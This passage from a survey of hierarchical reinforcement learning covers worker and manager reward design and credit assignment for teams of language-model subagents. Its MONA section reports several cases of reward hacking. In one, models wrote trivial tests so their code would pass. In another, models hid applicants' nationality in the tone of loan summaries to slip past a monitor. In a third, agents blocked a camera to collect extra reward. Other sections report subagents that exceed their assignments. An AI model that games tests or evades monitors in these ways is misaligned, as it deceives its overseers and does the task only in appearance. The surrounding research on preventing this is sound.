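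Manenti and Iannelli suggest that the worker's ability to reach tiles made the new task easier, but they recognise that earlier training could also bias the agent towards the old target. The task weight ζ should affect this bias. When ζ is zero, only the manager's values include reward for the old target. When ζ is above zero, the worker's values for reaching a tile include it too, so the worker may keep turning towards the old room until it learns that nothing is there. Manenti and Iannelli varied ζ when measuring learning speed but do not report varying it in the transfer test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

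Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of change by replacing some of a player's teammates with scripted ones it had not encountered in training. They compared their players with QMIX, a flat method that trains the team together, and with independent Q-learning, in which each player learns separately. The table gives the percentages of matches won and lost, averaged over five trained teams with 100 matches each. The rest were draws.

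| Teammates | Skill discovery, won–lost | QMIX, won–lost | Independent Q-learning, won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 46–39 | 55–23 | 36–46 |
| One scripted | 49–45 | 48–44 | 32–54 |
| Two scripted | 52–45 | 45–51 | 37–58 |

With familiar teammates, QMIX was clearly the best. With two scripted teammates, it lost more often than it won, while the skill-discovery players kept a small lead. Yang and colleagues suggest that their lower policies cope better because each one learned independently. This can't be the whole explanation, since the independent Q-learning players also learned separately and lost more matches when their teammates changed.

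All the skill-discovery players in this test had learned from both rewards. Yang and colleagues left out the version trained without the team's reward, which had a low win rate in training and would probably have done badly with any teammates. They also required one player to use the same attacking or defensive skill throughout a match. The team won 45 per cent of matches with the attacking skill and 43 per cent with the defensive one, about the same as when all the players chose freely. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a teammate's skill, but the result could be the same if the player largely ignored its assigned skill.

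## When a worker that sees the task reward stops following its subgoals

A worker with a mixed reward can get reward both for reaching its subgoal and from the task itself. The same actions often earn both. When they don't, training favours the actions with the larger weighted total, and the worker may abandon its subgoal. Whether it does depends on the weights, the sizes of the rewards and the worker's discount factor.

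### The condition for leaving a subgoal

Suppose the worker can either follow its subgoal or take a detour. Let G_follow and G_detour be the discounted goal reward it collects on each course, and T_follow and T_detour the discounted task reward. The detour pays the worker more if

w_task·T_detour + w_goal·G_detour > w_task·T_follow + w_goal·G_follow

If the detour brings more task reward than following the subgoal, this becomes

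w_task / w_goal > (G_follow − G_detour) / (T_detour − T_follow)

The numerator is the goal reward the worker gives up, and the denominator is the task reward it gains. The worker never leaves its subgoal for task reward if w_task = 0, and leaves it for any gain in task reward if w_goal = 0. If the detour brings less of both rewards, no choice of weights makes the worker take it.

All four quantities use the worker's own discount factor. If the worker is short-sighted, the change in task reward may therefore be positive when it would be negative under the principal's discount factor.

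### A waypoint and a detour

Suppose a worker earns a goal reward of 1 for reaching a waypoint, and the goal weight is 1. A detour earns it a task reward of 3 but puts the waypoint out of reach.

If the waypoint leads to no task reward, the worker gives up a subgoal reward of 1 for a task reward of 3, so it takes the detour once w_task exceeds 1/3. The principal benefits because it gets 3 instead of nothing.

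Suppose the waypoint leads to a task reward of 10, sixty steps later. The principal prefers the 10 to the detour's 3. But a worker with a discount factor of 0.95 values the 10 at 10 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.46. To this worker, the detour seems to bring 2.54 more task reward, so it takes the detour once w_task exceeds 1/2.54, or about 0.39. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worker values the 10 at about 5.5. Following the subgoal then brings more of both rewards, so the worker never takes the detour.

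| Beyond the waypoint | Worker's discount factor | Value to the worker of the later reward | Takes the detour if w_task exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10, sixty steps later | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 10, sixty steps later | 0.97 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| 10, sixty steps later | 0.99 | 5.47 | Never |

The ideal worker would ignore the useless waypoint and follow the valuable one. At a discount factor of 0.95, only task weights between 0.33 and 0.39 work, and a designer would struggle to find such a narrow range when rewards vary from place to place. At 0.99, any task weight above 1/3 works, so raising the discount factor helps more here than tuning the weights. Vezhnevets and colleagues used a worker discount factor of 0.95 in most of their Atari games, where sixty steps last about four seconds of play.

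The example rests on several assumptions:

- The waypoint and the detour are equally close, and the worker can reach only one of them.
- The worker estimates both returns correctly.
- Its return includes rewards that arrive after it reaches the waypoint.
- Later subgoals are worth the same to it on either course.
- The manager does not change its choice in response.

The threshold depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If the worker's return stops when its subgoal ends, as in MAXQ, the worker ignores the 10, so the threshold is 1/3 for both waypoints and no task weight makes the worker treat them differently. The same is true of a worker that has never collected the 10 and so expects nothing beyond the waypoint. If its task weight is above 1/3, it learns to take the detour and may seldom visit the waypoint again, so it may never discover the 10, even with a discount factor of 0.99.

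In other situations, the worker is clearly right to leave its subgoal for a while. Suppose the detour delays the worker by only four steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the worker gives up about 0.19 of goal reward and gains about 2.91 of task reward, so it takes the detour once w_task exceeds about 0.06. The principal then receives 13 instead of the 10 it would get from a goal-only worker.

When the goal reward arrives at every step, whether a worker gains by leaving its subgoal to collect task reward also depends on how long the detour takes. Suppose the task reward has three times the weight of the goal reward. In feature control, one task point then equals the goal reward from sixty steps of following the subgoal perfectly, so a thirty-step detour for that point could increase the worker's total reward. In FeUdal Networks, one point equals only three such steps, so the same detour could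 not.

### When leaving helps the principal

Whether the principal benefits depends on whether the manager chose a good subgoal and whether the task reward measures what the principal wants. As an example of a flawed reward, suppose the detour still earns 3 from the environment but also does damage that the reward leaves out, so its true value to the principal is −5. The table gives the true value of each course to the principal.

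| Manager | Task reward | Worker follows the subgoal | Worker takes the detour | Better for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 10 | 3 | Withholding |
| Wrong | Sound | 0 | 3 | Mixing |
| Right | Flawed | 10 | −5 | Withholding |
| Wrong | Flawed | 0, or −5 if the subgoal causes the same damage | −5 | Withholding in the first case, neither in the second |

When the manager is right and the reward is sound, a short-sighted worker trained on a mixed reward loses the principal 7 points. The loss disappears if the worker looks far enough ahead, and mixing may even help if the subgoal leaves out details that the worker can learn from the task reward.

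When the manager sets a bad subgoal but the task reward is sound, mixing the task reward into the worker's reward gains 3 points. This matters most after training, when the manager is no longer being updated. During training, a worker that follows a useless waypoint at least provides evidence that it is useless.

A worker usually can't tell a good subgoal from a bad one, so it treats both alike. With a sound reward, taking the detour gains the principal 3 when the manager is wrong and loses 7 when the manager is right, so an obedient worker is better for the principal if the manager is right more than 30 per cent of the time. This suggests lowering the task weight as the manager improves. Yang and colleagues lowered it during training, but they did so to make skills recognisable.

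A manager's subgoals can be right even when the task reward is flawed, either because a person chooses them or because none of the available subgoals leads to the harm that the reward encourages. In those cases, withholding the task reward from the worker protects the principal, because the worker has no reason to seek that reward outside its subgoals. Mixing the task reward into the worker's own reward would encourage it to find flaws that the manager could not have exploited.

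If the manager itself learns from the flawed reward, it may set the damaging detour as a subgoal, and a goal-only worker will carry it out like any other subgoal. Withholding the reward from the worker still helps a little, because the manager has to express its plan as subgoals. A person who checks them might notice the detour, provided they are readable.

### What the manager learns when the worker leaves

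Suppose a mixed worker takes the detour every time, whichever waypoint the manager sets. The manager receives a task reward of 3 in each case, so it learns that both waypoints are worth 3 and has no reason to prefer the better one. If the worker had followed its subgoals, a manager with a discount factor of 0.99 would have valued the waypoints at 0 and about 5.5.

The estimate of 3 correctly predicts what happens with this worker, but not what the waypoint itself leads to. The error shows up when the designer replaces the worker, lowers its task weight or lets a person choose subgoals using the manager's values.

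*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* avoids this false lesson by having managers learn only from commands that were obeyed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) keeps the experience from disobeyed commands but, like HAC, replaces the manager's subgoal with the state the worker reached.

This replacement only partly solves the problem when the worker deliberately abandons its subgoal. The record now correctly pairs a request for the detour with a reward of 3, but it still contains nothing about what lies beyond the waypoint, because the worker did not go there. The manager may learn to request the detour every time and never find the reward of 10.

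Something similar can happen in FeUdal Networks, whose learning rule turns the manager's direction towards any detour by the worker that went better than expected. The manager then starts to set subgoals that match what the worker was already doing. Subgoal attainment would be high, even though the manager was adapting to the worker. Experimenters therefore have to test whether a worker follows its subgoals by using ones that the manager did not adapt to the worker's behaviour.

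### Options trained only on the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a system with no goal reward (w_goal = 0). Its lower-level policies, called options, each have a rule for when to stop. The manager picks an option, which acts until it stops, and then the manager picks again. Training adjusts every part of the system to increase the task return, and the designer specifies only the number of options.

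For the stopping rule, the system compares the value of continuing with option o in the state s′ it has reached, Q(s′, o), with the value V(s′) of letting the manager choose afresh:

A = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Training makes the option more likely to stop in that state if A is negative, and less likely if A is positive. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that under this rule, an option lasts longer when it is worth more than the expected value of switching.

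But if the manager always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) equals that value, so A is at most zero. Each update then either makes stopping more likely or changes nothing. Bacon and colleagues observed that their options tended to get shorter during training, as they had expected. An agent that chooses each action separately can in theory solve any such task, so the task return gives no reason to keep an option going.

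Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two ways such systems tend to degenerate. In one, the manager changes options at every step and so controls each action. In the other, a single option solves the whole task and the manager has nothing left to decide. Either way, the system becomes an ordinary flat agent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) also describes both, attributes them to poorly chosen settings, and illustrates the second with a path on which one option is active in every state.

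The task return doesn't penalise either outcome. The single-option outcome may also reinforce itself, because an option that starts slightly ahead gets chosen more often, so it gets more training and pulls further ahead.

Neither outcome is inevitable. Bacon and colleagues trained the system for 1,000 episodes in a grid of four rooms and then moved the target. Averaged over 350 runs, the system recovered faster than two flat learners. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although no reward was tied to doorways. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a version with two options used one mainly for moving up and the other for moving down. Workers trained only on the task reward can learn distinct behaviours, and a system built from them can adapt to a new target.

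To keep options from getting shorter in the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to A. Suppose the best option is worth 5 and the current one 4.995. A is then −0.005, which would make the current option more likely to stop. Adding the margin raises the total to 0.005, so training makes the option more likely to continue. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar margin that Harb and colleagues later used, called a deliberation cost. It represents how much better a new option should be before it replaces the current one.

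Another remedy is to have the agent act on one stopping rule while learning another. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Harutyunyan and colleagues used this to learn about short options while acting with longer ones. This is meant to combine the efficiency of long options with the flexibility of short ones.

These remedies affect how long an option lasts, but they don't give it an aim that an observer could check. The label "option 3" still refers to whatever behaviour training produced. A large margin can also cause the opposite problem, where one option runs for the whole task because switching never seems worthwhile.

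### Flawed rewards and approval of each step

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action lets a later one earn the reward and neither achieves much alone. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA leaves out the later rewards. In their place, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

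r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, as long as the overseer can see that the step is useful. But a reward that arrives later does not reinforce the step that led to it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one score for writing valid and correct tests, and another for the share of its own tests that its code passed. The first score did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered.

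After about 500 training steps, models trained the ordinary way repeated a single easy test ten times. For one sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. MONA-trained models passed fewer of their own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the result held across ten runs of each. The prompts told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

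The condition for leaving a subgoal helps explain the failure. If the test score is treated as the goal reward, a correct but trivial test earns as much as a demanding one. The model loses no goal reward by writing trivial tests, so the threshold is zero and any weight on the later code reward gives it an incentive to write them. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code reward, but raising its weight would not have removed that incentive. Under MONA, the code reward no longer affects how the model learns to write tests.

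In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model relying on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

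Models trained the ordinary way scored above 0.4. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for references to nationality rarely penalised them. MONA-trained models scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made little difference to their results.

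The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn reward for both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment's released data, the ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

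#### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained on the full outcome, because it can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

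How much is lost depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future value of the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. These results don't show how well an imperfect overseer will do.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with approval from a trained classifier. The best version never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The trials were small, mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to exploit it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the classifier's approval was safe.

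#### How far a worker resembles a MONA agent

Although MONA and reward hiding differ in other ways, both stop distant task rewards from shaping what the agent learns to do now. A worker that sees only goal reward has no incentive to set up an exploit that would bring task reward after its subgoal ends, unless setting it up also brings goal reward.

MONA can keep the immediate task reward. In the waypoint example, a MONA agent would receive the detour's reward of 3 immediately, so it would take the detour unless the overseer's approval favoured the waypoint by more than 3. An overseer that knew about the later reward of 10 could give that much approval. MONA is therefore closer to rewarding a worker for estimated progress than to rewarding it for obedience.

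The most important difference is the source of the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues warn that approval should not depend on the outcome of the agent's action in the environment. When they based approval in the loan task on a frozen model's decisions, hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions.

A manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning normally learns its value estimates from observed outcomes. If the task reward is flawed, the manager learns to assign high value to behavior that exploits the flaw, and a worker rewarded according to those estimates learns that behavior. MONA's protection therefore does not extend to a system such as HAAR. It could apply where the worker's steps are approved by a person or by a model that judges plans without learning from their results.

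Workers also plan over more than one step, and a worker that optimises its reward over ten steps can learn an exploit that fits within those ten. In the camera task, agents trained to look further ahead became more likely to block the camera. An agent trained with MONA can still learn an exploit that fits within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

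### A separate reward for how the worker acts

A task reward may be incomplete without being wrong. It might give a robot credit for delivering supplies but not for avoiding hazards on the way. Adding such a reward to the worker's goal reward would not teach the worker to avoid those hazards.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, give each level its own extra reward for following human instructions. The manager's reward covers which subtask to choose, given the previous one. The worker's covers how to carry out the current subtask:

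r_worker = r_subtask + r_instructions

The worker receives no direct reward for the overall task. GPT-4o, a language model, writes both extra rewards as code from a plain-language description.

Qian and colleagues compared this with giving both levels one extra reward that could not depend on the current subtask, and with giving no extra reward. In Rescue World, the worker had to avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies. In the household simulation iTHOR, it had to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. The table gives average scores for following these two rules; higher is better.

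| Extra reward | Rescue World | iTHOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.46 | −23.38 |
| One shared reward | −2.62 | −35.20 |
| Separate rewards for each level | −0.69 | −3.75 |

The difference in iTHOR comes from what the worker's reward can depend on. The rule applies only while the robot is on its way to pick up or deliver an egg, and it is hard to tell from the robot's position whether it is doing so. The shared rewards penalised being near the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down, so the robot did not learn to avoid the stool on the way. In Rescue World, the worker's state shows whether it is carrying supplies, and the shared reward did nearly as well.

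For the two designs with extra rewards, the averages include only candidates that completed the overall task. A third test, set in a kitchen, used fixed workers, so it doesn't examine how to reward them. None of the workers received the task reward, so the experiment doesn't compare withholding that reward with mixing it in. It does show that a designer can correct a worker's behaviour without giving the worker the task reward.

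An extra reward can still draw the worker away from its subgoal. Suppose entering a hazardous zone carries a penalty of 2, reaching the subgoal earns a reward of 1, and the only route crosses the zone. The worker gets more reward by staying where it is. To guard against this, Qian and colleagues discarded workers that earned too little subtask reward, then trained a manager on top of the rest. They also gave the language model the approximate size of the task reward so that the extra rewards would be neither too weak nor too strong.

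### Measuring obedience as the task weight changes

A limited literature search found no study that measures subgoal attainment while varying the task weight. Vezhnevets and colleagues varied the goal weight in FeUdal Networks but reported only scores. Manenti and Iannelli varied the task weight in feudal Q-learning and reported how quickly the system learned.

The closest evidence comes from a different test of FeUdal Networks. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded subgoals that the manager had set in *Seaquest*, then gave the worker one of them for a whole episode. Different subgoals sent the submarine to different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. In a 3D water maze, holding random subgoals fixed for 200 steps also produced different paths. These workers, trained on both task and subgoal reward, clearly responded to their subgoals. But Vezhnevets and colleagues did not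 measure how closely the workers moved in the requested direction, or whether they would have abandoned that direction for a nearby task reward.

*Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) proposes using the worker's goal reward, instead of a separate distance calculation, to measure how reachable a subgoal is. A measure like this could track how well the worker reaches its subgoals, as long as it leaves out the task reward.

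A direct test would train workers that differ only in their task weight and give them all the same subgoals, chosen by the experimenter. Some subgoals would lead to a large later reward and others to nothing, with a smaller reward off to one side in both cases. Based on the waypoint example, workers with a discount factor of 0.95 should start to abandon the useless subgoals at a task weight of about 0.33 and the valuable ones at about 0.39. With a discount factor of 0.99, they should abandon only the useless ones.

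## The same choice in training teams of language-model agents

Developers now build teams of language-model agents that call tools such as a search engine or a code editor. One agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task and assigns parts of it to subagents. The orchestrator is the manager and each subagent is a worker, but the subgoal is a written instruction instead of a tile, a direction or a numbered skill.

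*SwarmBench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates subagents during the task and gives each one a role, a model to run on, a set of tools and a prompt. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator also sets a budget for the work. The subagent carries out its instruction and returns a result, and the orchestrator then delegates again or gives the final answer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls, according to Kimi's website.

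Some developers train such teams by reinforcement learning, usually with a task reward that depends only on the final answer. They then have to decide what each subagent should learn from that one result.

### Dividing one outcome among many subagents

A common training method has the team attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If R is the reward for one attempt, its advantage is

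A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If every subagent receives the team's advantage, training reinforces all the actions of a subagent that returned nonsense in a successful attempt, and makes a subagent that did excellent work in a failed attempt less likely to work that way again.

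These errors partly average out over many attempts, because good work makes success more likely. But the difference in average reward may be small. If good work by one subagent raises the team's chance of success from 45 to 55 per cent, it earns only 0.1 more than poor work on average, while the reward for each attempt is either 0 or 1. An accurate check of the subtask would give good work 1 and poor work 0 every time.

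Zhang (2026) surveys training methods in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Some developers train only the orchestrator. Others also train the subagents, rewarding them for the shared outcome, their own results or a combination of the two. Zhang notes that a shared reward allows free-riding, where a subagent contributes almost nothing but gets the same credit as the others.

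### Training only the orchestrator

The simplest way to avoid giving subagents the wrong credit is not to train them. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, do this in a system called Puppeteer. At each step, the orchestrator picks one agent from a pool whose members differ in their underlying model, way of reasoning and tools. Only the orchestrator learns, from the return

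R_T = r − λC_T at the last step, and R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t before it

where r is the quality of the final answer, C_t is the computing cost of step t, and λ sets how much cost matters. An agent that does poor work may get picked less often, but its own behaviour does not change.

Dang and colleagues tested Puppeteer on mathematics, general knowledge, software writing and sentence writing. When every agent ran on the same small model, training the orchestrator raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.61. With a mixture of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the scores for mathematics and software fell. Better selection can therefore help a lot without any change to the subagents, but not always.

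Moonshot also trains an orchestrator with frozen subagents, which are fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives two reasons, unstable training and ambiguous credit. A correct final answer does not mean that every subagent worked well, and a wrong one does not mean that they all failed. Moonshot therefore treats the subagents' results as observations from the environment. The orchestrator's reward is

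r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they complete. The r_parallel term discourages the orchestrator from always working alone, and the r_finish term discourages it from launching subagents without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so the orchestrator ends up learning from the final result alone.

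Freezing the subagents solves the credit problem only for them. The orchestrator can still get credit for launching a useless subagent if the attempt succeeds. Two systems from the second half of 2026 give the orchestrator more precise feedback. *E³-Orch* assigns credit to milestones within the task, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* also trains the orchestrator on feedback from its subagents.

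Frozen subagents also cannot improve. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, measured the effect of this with a main agent that plans and a subagent that searches and reads web pages. They first trained both on simple questions, then on harder questions either trained both or froze the subagent. Training both gave better results throughout on three benchmarks of web research and tool use, GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA. The experiment shows that training the subagent helps, but not which reward is best for it. Freezing the worker also worsened HIRO's performance on its harder navigation tasks.

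### Giving every agent the team's outcome

*WideSeek-R1* (2026) trains a lead agent and its subagents together to fill in tables with information from many sources. One model plays both roles, and every agent in an attempt gets the same advantage, based mainly on whether the finished table is correct. The paper's reason is that more complex ways of dividing credit could lead to reward hacking. Subagents have no separate score to exploit, but the shared reward doesn't directly measure each subagent's work.

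*WideSeek-R1* averages over the agents in each attempt so that attempts with more subagents don't carry more weight in training. With ten subagents and a lead agent, each agent counts for one-eleventh of the attempt's weight.

On the WideSearch benchmark, the trained team scored 40.0 per cent for the accuracy and completeness of individual table entries, compared with 31.2 per cent before training and 28.1 per cent for a single agent trained on the same data. In another test, the trained model played only one role and the untrained model played the other. Using the trained model for the lead agent or for the subagents gave similar gains on individual entries, but using it for the subagents was better for getting whole rows right.

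A shared outcome reward can therefore train useful subagents. *WideSeek-R1* does not test any other reward for them, so it is unclear whether more specific credit would have worked better.

It is also possible to keep the overall outcome as the reward but judge each role against a different expectation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses an agent that alternates between planning and execution. It has two value estimates. Both predict the task return, but the one for execution also takes the current subgoal into account:

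V_execution(s, z) ≈ expected task return from state s under subgoal z

Suppose a bad subgoal lowers the chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, and the worker carries it out as well as usual. The worker's average advantage is −0.4 if its results are compared with an expectation of 0.6, but zero if they are compared with 0.2, the expectation that accounts for the subgoal. Using an expectation that accounts for the subgoal can therefore reduce unfair blame for the manager's mistake, as long as the estimate is accurate. But this expectation doesn't make the worker follow the subgoal, since the worker still gains from any other action that raises the task return.

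### Rewarding each subagent for its own subtask

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, made the most direct comparison between a shared outcome and a reward for the subtask. In their method, RAO, any agent can create subagents, which can create subagents of their own. One model plays every role. An agent working on task X earns

R(X) = s(X) + λ × average of s over its immediate subagents

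where s is a success score between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, each agent earns reward only for its own assignment. Only the agent at the top is directly rewarded for the overall task, as under reward hiding.

The comparison used TextCraft-Synth, a text game in which an agent must craft an item from ingredients that may themselves need crafting. In one version, each subagent received a reward for completing its assignment, which a program can check. In the other, it received the top agent's reward. Gandhi and colleagues trained each version for 100 steps with λ = 0. Because subagents can greatly outnumber top-level agents, they also tried training with and without equal weight for each level of the hierarchy.

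| Subagents' reward | Success, levels weighted equally | Success, no weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Their own subtask | 89% | 75% |
| The top agent's outcome | 79% | 61% |

Rewarding subagents for their subtasks raised success by 10 points with equal weighting and 14 points without it. Equal weighting added 14 to 18 points, so the amount of training each level received mattered at least as much as the subagents' reward.

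TextCraft-Synth is well suited to subtask rewards because each subtask is a smaller version of the main task and the game can check it exactly. For web research and long documents, Gandhi and colleagues had to use another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the subagents' work. RAO also beat single agents on these tasks, but the researchers did not repeat the reward comparison, so the effect of less reliable scores is unknown. They also did not test a mixture of the two rewards.

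RAO compares every agent's reward with the average reward of the top-level agents in other attempts at the same task. If those top-level agents succeed 30 per cent of the time, a subagent that completes its subtask has an advantage of 0.7, so its success is reinforced even if the subtask was so easy that almost any attempt would succeed. Gandhi and colleagues accept that this baseline may be noisier than others, but they use it because a separate comparison for every subtask would be impractical.

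The second term in the reward, for delegating successfully, can also go wrong. Gandhi and colleagues tried rewarding the number of successful subagents instead of the share that succeeded. With λ = 0.4, ten successes then earn a bonus of 4 instead of 0.4. Agents learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, which the subagents completed exactly as asked, and the success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Rewarding the share avoided this.

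### Combining the subtask with the outcome

Hong and colleagues call their training method M-GRPO. It gives the subagent a mixed reward:

r_subagent = 0.1·r_format + 0.4·r_outcome + 0.5·r_subtask

The first term rewards an answer in the required format, the second is the main agent's score for the final answer, and the third is a language model's judgement of the subagent's own work. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward. In the notation for mixed rewards, w_task is 0.4 and w_goal is 0.5. The table compares this reward with the simpler ones, assuming a correct format and scores of either 0 or 1.

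| Subagent's work | Team's result | Outcome only | Subtask only | M-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Success | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Good | Failure | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Poor | Success | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Poor | Failure | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With these weights, good work in a failed attempt earns slightly more than poor work in a successful one. If the outcome had the larger weight, the order would reverse.

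Hong and colleagues call the balance between the weights of 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. They argue that too much weight on the outcome would penalise a subagent for the main agent's mistakes, while too much on the subtask would let it earn a high score without contributing to the final answer. These reasons are sensible, but they did not test other weights, so their results do not show that 0.4 and 0.5 work better than, say, 0.2 and 0.7, or that the mixture works better than either reward alone.

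The comparison between subagents is also imperfect. M-GRPO calculates each one's advantage relative to all the subagent runs for the same question, which may involve different subtasks. A subagent may therefore have a positive advantage mainly because it was assigned an easy search.

*ParaAgent* (2026) tests a different way of combining local and overall success. It trains a single agent that plans and makes several tool calls in parallel, so its results apply only indirectly to subagents. The agent earns positive rewards for good planning and execution only if the task also succeeds, much like the rule in *ARISE*. Removing this condition reduced success on both benchmarks, and on ToolBench it caused the largest drop of any reward change tested. Without the condition, the agent could earn reward for a consistent plan that left out tools the task required.

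### Subagents that go beyond their assignment

A subagent can also finish its subtask and then carry on with the rest of the task. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) reports this problem in a system where a main agent opens branches to work on subtasks. Each branch is meant to end with a report back once its subtask is finished, but agents trained only on the final outcome often continued with later work in the same branch. The outcome reward does not penalize this if the final answer is right.

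The proposed remedy keeps the final outcome as the main reward and adds penalties. If a language model judges that a branch has gone outside its assignment, every action in that branch receives a penalty Q of −0.2. Its advantage becomes

A = (R + Q, limited to between 0 and 1, − group mean) / group standard deviation

Because of the limits, the penalty has no effect in a failed attempt, where the reward is already 0. In a successful attempt, it lowers the reward from 1 to 0.8. If two of eight attempts succeed, a branch that exceeds its assignment in a successful one still has an advantage of about 1.27, compared with 1.73 if it had stayed within its assignment. Training still reinforces what it did, but less strongly. The penalty makes the advantage negative only when more than 80 per cent of the attempts succeed.

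The experiments used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. They measured how often branches stayed within their assignments and how many tasks the agent solved.

| Training | Research: stayed within assignment | Research: solved | Software: stayed within assignment | Software: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 49.2% |
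| Outcome only | 76.2% | 56.7% | 41.9% | 56.4% |
| Outcome and penalties | 89.5% | 62.0% | 75.4% | 58.0% |

Training on the outcome alone raised the scores considerably, while branches stayed within their assignments slightly less often. One would expect this if an agent trained on the task reward learns to solve the task but has little reason to respect the division of work. Adding penalties improved both measures. On the software problems, branches stayed within their assignments much more often, but the share of problems solved rose by only 1.6 points.

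This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty for exceeding an assignment, because the full method also penalises failed tool calls and long stretches of work in the main thread instead of in branches. A branch can also stay within its assignment without completing it, for example by searching for exactly what it was asked to find and finding nothing.

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) uses a similar penalty. In one role, its model chooses an earlier point in the work to continue from and writes an instruction; in the other, the same model carries out that instruction. The final outcome affects the credit for every action. In successful attempts at research tasks, an action outside the instruction also receives a penalty of 0.2. Unlike the branch penalty, this one applies only to that action, so one irrelevant search does not reduce the credit for nine useful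 ones.

In TreeFlex, the agent carrying out the instruction may propose an answer to the whole question without receiving this penalty. In some experiments, Li and colleagues instead penalised instructions that told this agent to produce a particular final answer, because they wanted the agent with the detailed evidence to decide when to propose one. Whether a subagent should answer the overall question therefore depends on how the designer has divided the work.

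*HIPIF* (2026) penalises a narrower failure, in which the agent repeats an action under one subgoal and gets the same result. A simple rule can detect this, so no language model has to judge the work. The penalty adds local information to the final outcome without giving the agent a score it could raise by appearing to do well. However, it covers only obvious mistakes, and an agent that keeps making slightly different useless searches would avoid it.

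### Inferring the overall aim

A worker trained from scratch learns about the task only from its observations and rewards. A language model has already learned a lot about what people usually want, and its instruction gives it further clues. If an orchestrator instructs a subagent to find the opening hours of three museums and the price of a train to the same city, the subagent can probably infer that someone is planning a trip, even if its reward depends only on finding the opening hours.

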